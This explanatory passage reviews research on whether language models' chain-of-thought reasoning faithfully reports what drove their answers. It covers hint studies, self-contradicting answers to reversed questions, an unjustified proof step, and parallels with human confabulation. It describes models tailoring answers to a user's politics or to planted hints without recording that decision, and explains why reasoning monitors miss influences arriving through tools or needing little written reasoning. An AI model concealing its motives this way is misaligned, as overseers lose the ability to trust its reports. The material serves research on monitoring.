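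Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates for the first two models don't apply to reasoning models generally. The rates also depend on the method used to classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict. Training to reason may help, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models.

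A model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) therefore searched the models' reasoning for a decision to tailor the answer. They tested 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also saw material that revealed the user's politics. This was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

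Every model recorded the decision more often when the preference was explicit than when it had to infer it, and more often when it came from the user's message than from a tool. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without any record of the decision. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *R* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the result is

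unrecorded share = F(1 − R).

If *F* were 50% and *R* were 40%, 30% of all answers would follow the preference with no record of why. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce the difference between the two sources.

Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers kept only questions on which the model took no firm side without the added material, but a model that then picked one of two sides at random would still match the preference about half the time. The actual match rates, averaged over the models, were between 43% and 58%. When a match is a coincidence, the model has not decided to follow the preference, so its stated reasoning cannot be expected to mention such a decision.

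Probes can detect an influence on a model's answer before the model writes any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes applied before the reasoning predicted whether the model would use a hint as well as a language model did after reading all of the reasoning. Early decoding helps expose a cause that the reasoning omits here, but only because the researchers had planted the hint and knew what to train the probes to find.

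### Incomplete explanations

No explanation can list everything that affected an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. In many of those cases, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer, so the model had been using the reasoning.

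A hint can also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Suppose a professor's suggestion leads a model to generate arguments for B, and those arguments then lead it to choose B. The reasoning shows the immediate cause of the answer but not why the model generated those arguments. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of such indirect effects by separating the hint's influence through the reasoning from its direct influence on the answer.

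They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, the chance of finding a mention of the professor's suggestion in 16 samples was close to 90%. This sounds high, but if each chain independently mentions the hint with probability *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶,

which reaches 89% when *p* is only 13%. A user normally sees one chain, not 16. For hints hidden in the formatting, extra samples made little difference, so incompleteness due to limited space can't explain all the omissions.

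The objection refutes the claim that unmentioned hints make the whole chain of thought a sham. It is less reassuring to someone who reads the reasoning to check whether a model followed an improper influence, because the reasoning leaves out the detail they need.

### Contradictory answers

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. They asked 15 leading models and one pretrained model each question ten times.

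In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were swapped, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

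A question pair counted as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because about 2% of the pairs were probably still ambiguous after filtering.

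A model might also contradict itself because different wording leads it to recall different facts. Arcuschin and colleagues can't rule this out for many pairs, but in about 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the model changed its argument and not the facts. Probes also found part of the lean towards yes or no in the activations before the reasoning began. This comes closest to showing that an early bias produces a false account, because the same early lean predicts opposite arguments for reversed questions.

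Unfaithful reasoning can also end in a correct answer. On one problem from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which some positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only n = 1 works. That answer is correct, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

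### How people explain their choices

Psychologists have long tested people in a similar way, by influencing a choice and checking whether the person's explanation mentions the influence. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. None of the shoppers gave position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it.

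Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, object that position was probably not the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. Shoppers who inspected the stockings from left to right may have preferred the last pair because it seemed at least as good as the others. A shopper who then praised its knit may have correctly reported her immediate reason. Zaman and Srivastava make the same kind of objection about hints that act through a model's reasoning.

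In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for another. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. Some justified the supposed choice by citing features found only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings.

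These explanations must be at least partly invented, because the choice they explain never took place. But the experiment doesn't show that people also invent the reasons for choices they did make. Better questioning also helps people notice the swaps. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment and had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants detected 80% of the swaps.

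Some striking explanations come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S., in 1978. They showed a snowy scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left, which controlled his speech and did not see the snow. He then chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

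Such cases are few, and the patients had long histories of epilepsy before surgery. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness*, also found two patients who could report the presence and location of objects anywhere in view, in words or with either hand. The separation may be less complete than in the classic account.

These experiments are more directly relevant to faithfulness than Libet's because they compare a stated reason with a known cause. Libet's students reported when they felt the urge to move, not why they moved. A shopper could know exactly when she chose a pair of stockings but be wrong about why, or give the right reason but misjudge the time by half a second.

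The comparison with models is still imperfect. The shoppers explained their choices afterwards, so their explanations couldn't affect those choices, whereas a model's reasoning comes before its answer and can change it. Thinking aloud is a closer human equivalent. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that what people say while working on a task is more reliable than their later explanations. A model also differs from P.S. because its reasoning isn't cut off from the cause. The hint stays in the prompt, and the model can draw on it at every token, so leaving the hint out of its reasoning doesn't necessarily mean the information was unavailable.

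### Reading reasoning as a safety check

A safety monitor is a person or program that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the model can't do the task without writing down intermediate steps. If a harmful plan needs a long calculation, the model has to write at least some of it down, where a monitor may recognize it. Even then, the model may leave out its motive or something that influenced its choice.

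On an easy task, a model can reach its answer without writing out its reasoning, so harmless written reasoning is weak evidence of a harmless process. How weak depends on the difficulty of the suspicious decision, which may have little to do with the difficulty of the whole task. A model might need many pages of reasoning to write a program but hardly any to decide to favour its user's politics or exploit a flaw in a test.

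For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues consider written reasoning more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers follow an improper hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. A mention then proves the influence. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the chance that the model followed one falls only from 10% to

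0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 7.7%.

If the model mentioned the hint in 90% of those cases, the chance would fall to 1.1%. Monitoring therefore requires knowing how often a model discloses the kind of influence being monitored, and this rate varies widely in the experiments with hints.

Gema and colleagues tested two language models as monitors. Access to the reasoning measurably improved detection by GPT-5.6-Luna, the newer of the two, when the user's preference had appeared in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool. An AI agent that reads emails and documents encounters many influences through tools.

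Boppana and colleagues suggest monitoring activations as well as text. A probe could flag cases where a model seems confident but still writes as if the question were open, or where a known type of hint is affecting the answer. A monitor could then resample the reasoning or remove the suspected influence and check whether the answer changes. But early, confident answers are normal on easy questions, so treating every one as suspicious would mostly raise false alarms.
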